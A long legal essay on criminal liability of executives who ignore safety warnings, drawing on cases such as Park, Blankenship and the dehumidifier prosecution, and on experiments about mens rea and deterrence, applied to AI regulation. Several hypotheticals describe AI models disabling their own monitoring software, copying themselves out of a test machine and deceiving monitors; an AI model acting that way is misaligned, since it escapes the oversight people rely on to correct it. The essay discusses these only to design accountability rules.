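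Prosecutors charged Acme and Park with breaking federal food law, and Acme pleaded guilty. Park testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could have done nothing more constructive about Baltimore. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. An appeals court reversed the convictions because the jury might have found him guilty without finding that he had done anything wrong.

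In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated the convictions by six votes to three. It held that food executives must seek out and correct violations and set up measures to prevent them. Prosecutors must prove that an executive's position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent a violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. They need not prove that he knew about the violation or took part in it.

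An executive can argue in his defense that he was "powerless" to act. Once he produces some evidence of this, the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to act. The Court doubted that this defense would have helped Park, because a company president can deal with basic hygiene in 16 warehouses even if he cannot control daily conditions in 874 shops.

Four of the five counts concerned conditions inspectors found before the FDA wrote to Park about Baltimore, so the offence clearly did not require a warning. The jury heard about the Philadelphia letter because Park claimed he had good reason to trust his subordinates. Largely the same people handled sanitation in both cities, so the letter was evidence that he already knew his system had failed. A warning about one AI model could have the same effect. If a regulator told a chief executive that her safety team had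 missed a serious fault, she could hardly claim a year later that she had no reason to doubt the same team's work on the next model.

Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, agreed that an executive could be guilty of failing to take the care his position required. But he thought the trial judge had in effect told the jurors to convict Park if they considered him guilty. His criticism is strong because Park reacted to the January letter much as many executives would, and nobody asked the jury whether a careful president would have done more.

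Such a loose standard is easier to tolerate when the penalty is a $250 fine, but the offence also carried up to a year in prison. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison terms for two egg producers after their company's eggs caused a salmonella outbreak. One of the two judges in the majority agreed only because he thought the men had been negligent.

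No American AI law in force contains an offence like the one in Park. If a legislature created one, the powerlessness defence would rarely help an AI executive, because she could usually refuse to release a model even if she had no way to stop it from deceiving its monitors.

### Violation reports at the Upper Big Branch mine

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Don Blankenship was chairman and chief executive of Massey Energy, which owned the mine. Judge James Wynn (2017), in *United States v. Blankenship*, described the evidence against him in the light most favourable to the prosecution, as appeals courts do after a conviction:

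- Inspectors identified 549 violations at the mine in 2009. Many of the violations before the explosion involved poor ventilation or build-ups of combustible material, which were key factors in the disaster.
- Blankenship received daily reports of the violations.
- From mid-2009 a senior safety official at Massey warned him that they posed serious risks. The official said the attitude at many of the company's mines was "if you can get the footage, we can pay the fines".
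- Blankenship told the man in charge of the mine that it was cheaper to break the safety laws and pay the fines than to obey them.
- He ordered part of the mine to reopen although it lacked a legal return airway, the passage that carries used air out.
- Employees told him that understaffing was a key reason for the violations. Less than two months before the explosion, Massey cut the mine's staff, which he would have had to approve.

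The daily reports alone would have been weak evidence, since an executive can receive hundreds of reports and read few of them. Blankenship's remarks and orders were much stronger evidence, because they suggested he understood the problem and had decided not to pay for a solution. But Chris Blanchard, who ran the mine, testified under cross-examination that he had not conspired with Blankenship, and that the government had threatened to prosecute him if he did not testify to the grand jury.

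After a six-week trial, the jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to wilfully break mine safety laws, but acquitted him of securities fraud and of making false statements about safety to the financial regulator. The judge gave him the maximum sentence, one year in prison and a $250,000 fine. Because the offence was conspiracy, prosecutors did not have to prove he had caused the explosion.

The main legal dispute was about the word "wilfully". The trial judge had told the jury that a mine manager acts wilfully in any of these situations:

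1. He knows that a required safety measure is missing and purposely lets this continue.
2. He purposely does something that he knows will cause a violation.
3. He purposely fails to do what the rules require.
4. He acts, or fails to act, with reckless disregard for whether a violation will result.

His lawyers objected mainly to the last of these. They argued in the *Blankenship Appeal Brief* that criminal wilfulness requires at least knowing that the conduct is unlawful, which is the usual reading of *Bryan*, the Supreme Court's decision on unlicensed gun dealing. Wynn replied that the Court had described this meaning only as a general rule and had listed "careless disregard" among its examples of wilfulness. He also pointed out that an appeals court had already read "wilfully" in an older coal safety law to include reckless disregard, and that Congress kept the word when it replaced that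 law in 1977. Congress complained at the time that mine operators found it cheaper to pay penalties than to fix hazards.

The court could also draw on a gun dealer's case, where it had held that a few mistakes on official forms may be accidents, but that someone who keeps making them after repeated official warnings evidently does not care about the law. This reasoning gives later warnings more weight than earlier ones. An executive learns from the first report of a fault that there is a problem, and from the tenth that her response to the other nine has not worked.

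Coal industry associations argued that violations are unavoidable in mining, and that the ruling would make executives criminals for ordinary budget decisions. Wynn accepted that inadvertent violations might not be wilful, but said an executive could not excuse years of repeated violations as a hard choice between safety and production. Blankenship also argued that a jury could convict a man who sincerely wanted fewer violations. The judge compared such a man to a driver who sets off knowing his brakes don't work and is guilty even if he hopes to hurt nobody.

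The weakest part of the decision is its definition of reckless disregard. It covers someone who closes his eyes to a safety standard that he "should have known" about, which is closer to negligence than to the Model Penal Code's recklessness. The definition probably made little difference to Blankenship, given the evidence that he knew, but it could matter a great deal to an AI executive charged with wilfully defying a halt order under the FRONTIER Act. If a court followed *Blankenship*, an executive who suspected that a banned model was still running and did not check could be guilty even if she had not been wilfully blind.

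The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in October 2017, after the U.S. Department of Justice had defended it in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition*. Blankenship later obtained documents that, under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should have given him before the trial. In *United States v. Blankenship* (2021), the Fourth Circuit concluded that the documents would probably not have changed the verdict and let the conviction stand.

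### Six months of silence about burning dehumidifiers

Charley Loh and Simon Chu part-owned and ran two Californian companies that imported dehumidifiers made by Gree, a Chinese manufacturer. The Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to report "immediately" to the Consumer Product Safety Commission if they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect. Directors, officers and agents share this duty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*.

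According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Objections to Presentence Report and Sentencing Memorandum* (2024), Loh knew by July 2012 that some of the machines could overheat and catch fire, and had warned that the product needed a recall. Prosecutors also wrote that over the next two months, he and Chu circulated the Commission's recall handbook and discussed the civil and criminal penalties for withholding information.

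On 19 September they met representatives of the manufacturer, confirmed the cause of the fires and agreed to "handle it cold" for six to nine months. During that time, more customers and insurers reported fires, an outside laboratory confirmed that the machines were hazardous, and the men's own lawyer told them they had to report. They still did not report, and they kept selling the machines with false certificates of compliance with a safety standard. When they did report, in March and April 2013, they left out the defects and described the dehumidifiers as "safe for use as intended".

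From January to April 2013 alone, the two companies sold 285,596 defective dehumidifiers to retailers. One couple had bought theirs in December 2012, three months after the meeting. It caught fire in September 2017, causing at least $528,300 of damage and forcing them into temporary housing for about 11 months. They might never have bought it if Loh and Chu had reported on time.

In November 2023 a jury convicted both men of conspiring to defraud the United States and of knowingly and wilfully failing to report. Prosecutors asked for ten years for Loh. In June 2025 Judge Dale Fischer sentenced Loh to 40 months and a $12,000 fine, and Chu to 38 months and a $5,000 fine. According to Courthouse News, she refused the defence's request for probation and said the men had put their own finances above consumers' safety.

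Gree USA, one of the two companies, pleaded guilty and paid a $500,000 fine as part of a $91 million settlement. Its Chinese parent signed a deferred prosecution agreement instead, and a defence lawyer complained of a "two-tiered justice system". The complaint has some merit, because prosecutors said the manufacturer's representatives took part in the September meeting. Both men appealed to the Ninth Circuit (Cooley, *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report*, 2025). The court does not appear to have ruled as of early October 2026.

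Before 2008, Loh and Chu could not have committed this reporting offence until the Commission had sent a notice of noncompliance. That requirement gave people clear warning, but it also protected anyone who kept information from the regulator. Congress removed it in 2008. Executives are now liable if they "knowingly and willfully" authorise, order or carry out a violation, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Executives Sentenced Under CPSA for Not Reporting Product Hazards* (2025).

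Prosecutors have rarely used the wider offence. They first charged executives in 2019, so an executive considering silence in 2012 would have found no earlier conviction. Morrison Foerster's *Air Conditioner Recall Leads to Second-Ever Corporate Criminal CPSA Resolution* (2025) identifies only two companies that have settled criminal cases under the Act. The second was Royal Sovereign, which failed to report that its portable air conditioners could catch fire. A court fined it $8 million in 2026 (Peters & Peters, *Royal Sovereign International Inc. fined for wilfully failing to report*, 2026).

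### Whose knowledge counts inside a company

Loh and Chu owned and ran their companies, so prosecutors could easily decide whose knowledge mattered. In a large AI company, a tester might know that a model copied itself out of a test machine, a security engineer might know that the machine was connected to the internet, and a lawyer might know that the law requires the company to report an escape. If they never share what they know, nobody knows that the company has an escape to report. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) calls the general difficulty the "many hands" problem, in which something goes badly wrong at a company and no single person is clearly responsible.

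In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank failed to report 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000 to the government. The customer made each withdrawal by handing a teller several cheques, each for less than that amount. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what all its employees knew, so if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew the whole rule. The appeals court approved this instruction because companies divide their work and could otherwise avoid liability by dividing their knowledge too.

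Critics object that this method creates one guilty mind out of several innocent ones. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the method in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil case about false claims for government money. The court did not want a company to be liable based on scraps of "innocent" knowledge pieced together from employees who had never been in contact. The lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in 1997 that the bank decision was really about wilful blindness, and that later courts had read too much into it.

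The bank decision is narrower than its reputation suggests, because adding up the employees' knowledge established only that the bank knew about the rule and the withdrawals. The jury also had to find that the bank acted wilfully, and flagrant indifference to its duties was enough for that. A court could treat the AI company the same way. The three employees' knowledge would show that the company had received the necessary information, but the prosecutor would still have to prove why nobody put it together. A rule against testers emailing lawyers would be better evidence of flagrant indifference than an accidental gap between two departments.

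Even a successful case of this kind may leave the people in charge unpunished. Prosecutors relied on collective knowledge against Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, after one of its gas pipelines exploded in 2010 and killed eight people. A jury convicted the company of breaking pipeline safety rules, and the judge fined it $3 million, the legal maximum, but prosecutors charged no individuals.

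Australia's federal criminal code lets prosecutors prove a company's fault from its culture, meaning its attitudes, policies, rules and practices. A company can be guilty if its culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the violation, or if it failed to create a culture that required compliance. In British corporate manslaughter cases, jurors may likewise consider attitudes and accepted practices that encouraged a safety failure. The saying at Massey about paying the fines is the kind of evidence that would be relevant under these laws.

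"Culture" is a vague basis for a conviction, and Australian prosecutors have rarely relied on it. Both sides can easily find evidence about it, such as safety statements in the company's handbook or a few cynical jokes in chat messages. The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant suggests looking instead at a company's systems and inferring that it intends what they are set up to do. If release software approves a launch automatically unless a manager objects within five days, the company has chosen to launch models when nobody answers a warning. If engineers closed 60 of last year's 80 critical findings without a retest, this is good evidence of what the company tolerates, even if its written policy is stricter.

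Evidence about a company's systems is better suited to convicting the company than individuals. To imprison an executive, a prosecutor should still have to prove what the executive personally knew, or that she designed the system to keep warnings from reaching her. A company still knows about a warning it received last year, but a newly appointed executive has not received that warning until someone shows it to her.

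### From notice to guilt

An offence based on notice would punish a person for failing to respond adequately to a warning, whether or not anyone was later hurt. Imagine that an outside evaluator emails an AI company on 1 June to report that its newest model switched off its own monitoring software in nine of 50 trials. The prosecutor would have to prove five steps:

1. **A credible report arrives.** Email records show when the company received it. It is credible if the evaluator describes the trials well enough for an engineer to repeat them.
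2. **A person with authority understands it.** An unopened email shows only that the report arrived. A reply from the head of product asking whether the fault affects the public version shows that she understood it.
3. **A duty to act exists.** A statute, a regulation or an order must require her to correct the fault, report it or stop the model. If no law does, she can lawfully ignore the evaluator, however foolish that is.
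4. **Time to act passes.** She needs long enough to check the finding and respond.
5. **She takes no adequate action.** Adequate action could be a tested repair, a restriction on the model's use or a withdrawal. Forwarding the email to a colleague is not enough if she never asks what he did with it.

Under *Park*, the prosecutor can skip the second step, so an officer can be guilty without understanding or even seeing the report. This is too harsh for an offence that carries a long prison term.

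The dehumidifier rules show how to handle the fourth step. The Commission's regulations normally allow five working days for information to get from an employee who has it to the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting. They allow ten working days for an investigation, unless the company can justify taking longer, and 24 hours to report once the company has reportable information. Loh and Chu waited about six months. An AI law could use similar periods for most findings, but three weeks is a long time when millions of people are already using the model, so the law could require temporary restrictions during the investigation if the reported danger is serious enough.

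The source of a warning affects what it proves and what it should require.

| Warning | What it helps to prove | What the executive might answer | Reasonable legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's memo | Someone inside had seen the fault and could explain it | It never reached her, or other engineers disagreed | A duty to send serious findings to a named officer, who must answer them |
| Outside evaluator's finding | An independent expert had tested the model and told the company on a known date | The evaluator tested an older version or misunderstood the product | A duty to investigate and respond by a deadline, with criminal liability for a reckless failure |
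| Whistleblower's complaint | Someone thought that normal channels had failed | It went to the regulator and nobody told her | A duty to investigate from the day the company learns what it alleges |
| Regulator's order | She knew what she had to stop, and when | The order was unclear or unlawful | Disobedience is itself a crime, provided that a court can review the order quickly |

A regulator's order is the simplest basis for a prosecution, but it is not always the best evidence of danger. An executive may learn far more about the fault from an engineer's memo with logs attached than from a two-page order. A prosecutor with both could use the memo to prove what the executive knew about the risk and the order to prove what she had to do.

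Whistleblowers need separate treatment because a confidential complaint may give the company no notice. California's SB 53 partly solves this by requiring large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for employees' concerns about catastrophic risk. The company must update the employee monthly and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least every three months, except for anyone the employee accuses of wrongdoing. These records would make it hard for a director to deny having heard about a serious concern, but three months is too long to wait if the concern is urgent.

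### Too many warnings

If a warning can expose an executive to prosecution, employees may write more warnings to protect themselves. American banks already have this problem because they face penalties for failing to report a suspicious transaction but rarely suffer for reporting an innocent one. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The economist Előd Takáts has argued that heavy penalties for failing to report can leave investigators with less useful information, because the important reports become harder to pick out.

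The same could happen inside an AI company. A manager who receives 2,000 memos a year marked "critical" cannot give each one much thought, and may miss the one that matters. It would help to set a severity threshold, so that the offence could cover only ignoring reports that identify a specific way the model could cause death, serious injury or major damage, and that include evidence someone can check. A general sense of unease about a release would not qualify, but a report of nine failures in 50 trials, with logs, probably would.

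The threshold must not be so high that it excludes early signs of danger. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would set it too high, because few early findings point clearly to a disaster that large. The law also should not let the executive who wants the release decide alone whether a finding qualifies.

### Hindsight and honest disagreement

After a disaster, the jury will read the memo that predicted it, but may never see the 300 others warning of disasters that did not happen. A danger that looks obvious at trial may have been one of dozens of plausible worries at the time.

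Such prosecutions can go badly wrong. In 2009 a group of experts assessed the earthquake risk in the Italian town of L'Aquila, and six days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people. In 2012 a judge convicted six scientists and a civil protection official of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, largely because people had felt reassured and stayed indoors. An appeals court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and cut the official's sentence to two years. The scientists were right to say that nobody can predict earthquakes, but they spent two years facing prison.

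AI researchers also disagree about many risks. One expert may read nine failures in 50 trials as evidence that a model is trying to escape supervision, while another may blame a badly written test. An executive who listens to both and sides with the second may not be reckless, even if the second expert is wrong.

Under a documented-response defence, the person warned would be not guilty if, within the deadline, she recorded the report's claims, whom she consulted, what she decided and why, and then carried out her decision. Once she produced this record, the prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it was a sham or that no reasonable person in her position could have thought the response adequate. The jury would then judge her mainly by a document she wrote before anyone knew the outcome.

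The defence would distinguish sensibly between the three American cases. Park could have used it for the March 1972 count if he had recorded the plan for Baltimore and checked that his staff were carrying it out, although his trust in much the same team that had failed in Philadelphia would have counted against him. Blankenship could have produced a record of his decisions, but it would have shown that he cut staff after employees told him that understaffing was causing violations. Loh and Chu could not have kept an honest record without admitting their guilt.

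Companies would no doubt produce standard forms for these responses, and some executives would sign them without thinking. A form that gives the same three reasons for dismissing 40 different findings would be poor evidence of good faith, and prosecutors could compare the official reasons with what the executive told colleagues privately. The defence would still let some careless executives go free, but that is acceptable for an offence that carries prison, particularly if the regulator can fine the company for an unreasonable response.

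### A reason not to look

The hardest objection is that a notice-based offence, like grading by state of mind, can reward ignorance. The coal associations made a similar argument in *Blankenship*, predicting that managers would avoid detailed oversight of safety if knowing about violations could make them criminals. Wynn answered that a manager who deliberately ignores safety rules is also reckless, so avoiding oversight would not protect him.

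His answer works only if prosecutors can prove that the manager was looking away. Blankenship received daily violation reports because federal inspectors visited the mine and wrote citations, whether or not he wanted them. If Massey had inspected its own mine, he might have received far fewer reports, and the case against him would have been much weaker. AI developers still do much of their own testing, so they have more control over how many warnings exist.

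A duty to investigate would reduce this control. The law could require people outside the product team to run specified tests before release and send the results to a named officer. It could also require that officer to follow up any credible sign of serious danger.

Consumer product law combines such a duty with two levels of fault. For civil penalties, a company "knowingly" breaks the law if it would have learned the truth by taking reasonable care. The criminal offence requires proof that the violation was both knowing and wilful. An AI law could likewise fine a company that should have investigated and reserve prison for an executive who understood the warning or deliberately avoided it.

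People who report a danger also need protection. Experiments in other settings suggest that the threat of punishment can discourage people from reporting errors, and the engineer who finds a dangerous fault is sometimes the one who caused it. If prosecutors could use her report to charge her for the original mistake, she would have a strong reason not to write it. A law could bar them from using a prompt and honest internal report against its author, but let them use it against an executive who read it and did nothing.

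## Experiments and statistics on fault grading and deterrence

Legislatures that grade offences by state of mind and add prison terms assume that jurors can tell a knowing act from a reckless one and that executives will respond to the threat of prison. Psychologists, economists and criminologists have tested both assumptions and found better support for some parts of the law than for others, though they usually studied online volunteers, students or companies in older industries.

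### Sorting knowing from reckless conduct

For *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Shen, Hoffman and colleagues wrote 30 short plots in which a man called John does something harmful or potentially harmful. In one, he throws a small rock out of his garden and it hits a neighbour's window. Each plot had five versions that differed only in John's state of mind: he wanted the harm, was practically certain of it, was aware of a substantial risk, was careless, or was blameless. The researchers gave 201 American adults definitions based on the Model Penal Code, showed each person one version of every plot, and asked them to match it to a definition.

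*Decoding Guilty Minds* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar test for knowledge of facts, which is closer to the question in a false-certificate case. Its nine plots included an insurance claim containing false information. These stories did not state what John was thinking, so readers had to infer it from what he saw, heard and did. The table shows how often people chose the answer the researchers considered correct or most fitting.

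| John's state of mind | About a harmful result (2011) | About a fact (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% | Not tested |
| Knowing | 50% | 81% |
| Reckless | 40% | 40% |
| Negligent | 48% | 53% |
| Blameless | 88% | 74% |

Random guessing would have been right about 20% of the time in the 2011 test, so these readers had some understanding. But they recognised recklessness in only two stories out of five, although the wording made the answer nearly explicit. Nine criminal law professors sorted the same stories with 84% accuracy, which suggests that training helps.

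The 2018 figures are more encouraging for a law on false certificates. When John had opened the bag and seen the drugs, most readers agreed that he knew what was in it. When he had only received hints, such as a relative's wink, 28% said he knew, 40% said he was reckless and 30% said he was negligent. The researchers accepted that all three answers were plausible. An officer who reads a message that a test failed resembles John after he looked in the bag. If she notices only that the testing team has gone quiet, jurors may well disagree at first about whether she knew, was reckless or was negligent.

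Shen and colleagues also asked other groups how severely John should be punished, on a scale from 0 to 9. People punished purposeful harm most and blameless harm least, with negligence in between, which is consistent with the Code. But they punished knowing and reckless harm about equally. The difference was statistically significant in only six of the 30 plots, and in one of those six, people punished the reckless version more. Reading the legal definitions made no difference, and even people who sorted the stories well did not clearly punish the two states of mind differently.

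The wording may have caused part of the problem. Many of the reckless stories had described John as choosing to ignore the risk, which may have made him sound worse than in the knowing stories. Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014), in *The Language of Mens Rea*, removed such phrases, simplified the definitions and tested 1,613 more people. The share of readers who recognised recklessness rose from 42% to 70% when John "realizes there is some risk" instead of realising that harm is "very likely". Across all the reworded reckless stories, the share was 59%. People still punished knowing and reckless conduct alike, so confusion over the definitions cannot be the whole explanation. Many people seem to think that someone who takes a serious risk for no good reason is about as bad as someone who is sure harm will result.

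In earlier research by the legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley, by contrast, subjects did hold people more responsible for knowing offences than for reckless ones. But each subject saw every version of the story, so the differences were hard to miss. The later design is more realistic, because a juror hears about one defendant and has nobody to compare her with.

None of these experiments included lawyers, witnesses or lengthy jury deliberations. The 2011 and 2014 stories also concerned harmful results, where "knowing" means being practically certain that the result will occur. Few safety offences would require that. Since judges usually choose the sentence in American criminal cases, it matters less that ordinary people would punish the two states of mind alike. The more serious problem is that a juror who misclassifies the conduct may convict the defendant of the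 wrong offence.

Jones, Montague and Yaffe report in *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain* that knowing and reckless mental states differ in the brain. This supports the idea that the distinction is real, but brain scans do not solve the problem for jurors, who have to tell the two states apart using emails and testimony.

### How the choice of offences changes the verdict

Jurors may also convict on less than the law requires. In another of the 2018 experiments, Ginther and colleagues described a simple offence with no stated fault level, such as transporting an illegal drug, and asked people whether the defendant was guilty. For seven of the nine offences, about four out of five people convicted when he had strong grounds for suspicion, and roughly two out of three did when the evidence was weak but suspicious. Nobody had told these participants to require knowledge, but the researchers also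 describe the "puzzling impotency" of an instruction that did require it.

In a 2012 experiment by Pam Mueller, Lawrence Solan and Darley, people read about a worker who was electrocuted during an emergency repair. The versions varied in how likely his employer had thought this was. Even when the employer had put the risk at 3%, 35% of the people who read the reckless version concluded that he had acted intentionally. Jurors might similarly see evidence of intent in an AI company's safety case if it includes small probabilities of disaster, even though a careful company should write these down.

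Mott and Solomon (2026), in *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, found that a judge can change whether people think a defendant acted knowingly by mentioning a lesser state of mind. Their subjects read about a car thief who fled from the police, drove the wrong way down a highway and killed another driver. The thief was charged with knowingly causing death, and the judge defined "knowingly" as being aware that death was practically certain. When 202 people chose from a list of answers, 73% found that the thief had acted knowingly if the only alternative was "not knowingly". When the instructions also defined recklessness and "recklessly" was one of the choices, 17% did.

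Forcing people to pick one answer could have caused some of that drop, so the researchers ran a version with 198 people in which those who heard about recklessness answered a separate yes-or-no question about each state of mind. Hearing about recklessness still lowered the share who found knowledge, from 58% to 34%. In both versions, recklessness was not enough to convict him of the charge, so jurors could not use it as a compromise verdict. In another experiment, mentioning negligence reduced findings of recklessness in the same way.

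The lower figures are also nearer to the right answer. Driving the wrong way on a road with little traffic is extremely dangerous, but a fatal collision is not practically certain. When people could not choose "reckless", many apparently stretched "knowing" to cover conduct they thought was terrible. The exact percentages may not carry over to a courtroom, because each experiment used a single story and the researchers collected the answers online in 2017 without registering their analysis in advance. The direction of the effect is consistent, though. The FRONTIER Act has no lesser crime than wilful defiance, so a jury applying it might stretch "wilfully" in the same way.

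### People who prefer not to know

In 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published the best-known experiment on avoiding inconvenient information. Students chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. When they could see all the amounts, 74% chose the equal split.

Other students knew their own payment but not the stranger's. There was an even chance that the stranger's amounts were swapped, in which case the $6 option was better for both of them. Students could find out for free by clicking a button, but about 44% did not. When the amounts were the same as in the open version, only 38% chose the equal split. Many people who would share when they could see the consequences were therefore willing to take the extra dollar if they could avoid seeing them.

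The original groups were small, each with fewer than 40 people making decisions. But in 2023, Linh Vu and colleagues combined 56 comparisons from experiments of this type, covering 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. On average, 40% of people avoided information they could easily have obtained, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received the information automatically.

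An executive making a safety decision may risk lives rather than a stranger's $4, and she has colleagues, lawyers and perhaps a regulator, while the student in this game is anonymous and has no duty to look. Those differences should make the executive more careful. But she also has more than a dollar to gain, and a proper evaluation takes weeks rather than a click. The 40% figure therefore should not be applied to AI companies. The game does show that ordinary people avoid information to keep a clear conscience, even when they face no legal penalty.

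The students would also not meet the legal test for wilful blindness, because they thought there was an even chance of harm rather than a high probability, and most of them merely failed to press a button. The doctrine therefore covers only a small part of the behaviour the experiments measured.

The economist Zachary Grossman found in 2014 that fewer people avoided information when avoiding it required a deliberate choice. In his version of the experiment, 45% of people stayed ignorant when they had to click to see the stranger's payment. That fell to 25% when they had to choose explicitly between looking and not looking, and to 3% when the information would appear unless they clicked to avoid it. A company could similarly send failed safety tests to the responsible officer automatically. She could still refuse to open them, but she would have to do so deliberately, as few people in Grossman's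 experiment did, and her refusal would give prosecutors evidence.

In another variation, relevant to certificates with several signatures, Dana, Weber and Kuang had two students decide together, and the unequal payment went ahead only if both chose it. About two-thirds made the selfish choice, compared with 26% of those who decided alone. Each student in a pair could tell themselves that the other might prevent the bad result. FirstEnergy's reviewers, who each signed the same cover sheet about the Davis-Besse reactor, were in a similar position.

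### Prison, fines and inspections

Sally Simpson and colleagues carried out the main systematic review of corporate deterrence in 2014 for the Campbell Collaboration, a research network. They gathered about a hundred studies of offences such as pollution, fraud and safety violations, and compared the effects of new laws, punishments, inspections and other regulatory policies. Legal changes alone had little measurable effect, and other single measures had mixed results. Combinations, such as inspections backed by penalties and advice on how to comply, reduced offending most consistently.

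The review is weak evidence that prison terms fail. Few of the studies were randomised experiments, and the offences, countries and outcomes varied greatly. Governments also prosecute executives so rarely that researchers have little data. A study may find no effect because the threat of prison does not work, or because executives correctly believed that nobody would carry it out.

The evidence on inspections is much stronger. California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some companies in high-risk industries for inspection. In a 2012 study, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of those workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that the agency did not choose. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. They found no sign that the inspections led to job losses. Because the selection was random,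 the difference is unlikely to reflect some hidden advantage of the inspected companies.

It is less certain whether inspections need penalties to work. Amelia Haviland and colleagues studied factories in Pennsylvania from 1998 to 2005. Inspections that led to penalties reduced injuries by an average of 19% to 24% a year over the next two years, while inspections without penalties had no clear effect. But inspectors fine companies where they find violations, and those companies have the most room to improve. Wayne Gray and John Mendeloff had found that the national effect of inspections with penalties shrank from 19% in the early 1980s to about 1% in the mid-1990s, so the Pennsylvania result may depend on its time and place.

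Publicizing penalties can reduce violations at other companies. From 2009 the federal workplace safety agency issued press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a threshold, usually $40,000. In a 2020 study, Johnson compared penalties just above and just below the threshold. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations at their next inspections. He estimated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same reduction.

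An inspector can see an unguarded saw in a factory, but evaluating an AI model may take specialists several weeks. There are also too few frontier developers for a randomised trial. Developers watch each other closely, so a public finding against one might influence the rest even more than in Johnson's study. If a regulator could fund either one long prosecution or a permanent team of testers, but not both, the existing evidence would favour the testers.

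Personal liability may still influence some executives. In 1996 Raymond Paternoster and Simpson asked business students how likely they were to commit offences such as price-fixing in invented situations. Threats of punishment mattered mainly to students who did not think the offence was very wrong, while those with strong moral objections said they would refuse anyway. The study measured stated intentions, not conduct, but it suggests that criminal penalties could help most with safety duties that executives regard as paperwork.

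### What happened after executives had to certify accounts

From 2002, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act required executives to certify their companies' accounts, which gave researchers a natural test of whether such signatures change behaviour. Gerald Lobo and Jian Zhou found in 2006 that companies reported their profits more cautiously after the change. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that, until 2002, companies had increasingly made their profits look better by adjusting accounting estimates, such as how many customers would fail to pay. That practice then declined, while it became more common to make profits look better by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research spending just before the end of the year.

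Neither study can isolate the effect of the signature, because the same Act also created a new regulator for auditors, strengthened audit committees and required reports on internal controls. Enron's collapse had also frightened executives. Companies might have become more cautious even without the signature requirement.

In June 2002, shortly before the Act, the securities regulator ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to the accuracy of recent accounts. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found no significant difference in share trading between companies that certified on time and those that did not, so investors apparently learned little from the oaths. Other researchers found that investors reacted positively, including to certifications by banks, whose accounts are especially hard for outsiders to check. None of these studies measured whether the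 executives had become more honest.

The shift from accounting tricks to cuts in real spending is the most useful finding for AI. If a law requires an officer to certify that the company ran 12 named tests, the company will probably run them, but it may take staff from tests the certificate does not mention. A regulator should therefore check the certificate and track the company's total spending on safety testing.

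The design of a certificate should not rely on the claim that people are more honest if they sign a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in. The claim comes from a well-known 2012 paper. Later experiments failed to reproduce the result, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found that data in its car-insurance experiment had been fabricated.

### Whether prosecution silences people who report incidents

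In surveys, doctors and nurses regularly say that fear of blame or legal action discourages them from reporting errors. Their answers show what they worry about, but not how many errors go unreported. Some may also cite fear when the real reason was having to fill in a long form at the end of a night shift.

Denmark saw one of the largest measured changes in reporting. Until 2001, air traffic controllers could be punished for mistakes that they reported, and journalists could obtain the reports. Parliament then made reports confidential and failure to report an offence. It also protected from punishment anyone who reported within 72 hours, except in serious cases such as gross negligence. Controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the reform and more than 900 in the year after.

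Most of the 60-fold increase in Danish air traffic incident reports within a year must have come from incidents that would previously have gone unreported. But the reform changed several things at once, and the duty to report, the confidentiality, the protection from punishment and the publicity for the new system could all have contributed. There was also no comparison group, and a count of reports does not show how many were useful.

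The Netherlands had the opposite experience. Prosecutors charged three people in air traffic control after two aircraft nearly collided at Amsterdam's airport in 1998. Representatives of the controllers later said that incident reports fell by about half. The figure comes from an interested party, and other changes may have contributed to the drop, but it fits the Danish evidence.

American pollution data help to separate the effect of protection from the effects of other changes. Since 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency has reduced penalties for companies that find and disclose their own violations. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if inspectors had recently visited them, and also where the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. The threat of enforcement matters because a company has little reason to accept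 leniency if it doesn't expect to be caught.

Good evidence about actual reports is scarcer in medicine. Amy Edmondson studied eight hospital units in 1996 and found more recorded medication errors where nurses thought they could discuss mistakes openly. The best explanation was that staff on those units hid fewer errors, not that they made more. The sample was tiny, and the nurses mostly feared their managers rather than prosecutors. The result is still relevant to AI regulators, because the developer that reports the most incidents may simply be the most candid.

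### Drafting with these results in mind

The experiments support using fewer grades of fault, separated by facts that jurors can find in the record. A law could create one offence for an officer who certified a test result that she knew was false, and a lesser one for an officer who saw a specific warning and released the model anyway. Negligence could continue to carry only civil fines. Drafters who wanted a much longer sentence for the worst cases could base it on whether the officer had read a finding that people might die. Jurors would find that easier to decide than whether she was practically certain of a death or only aware of a substantial risk.

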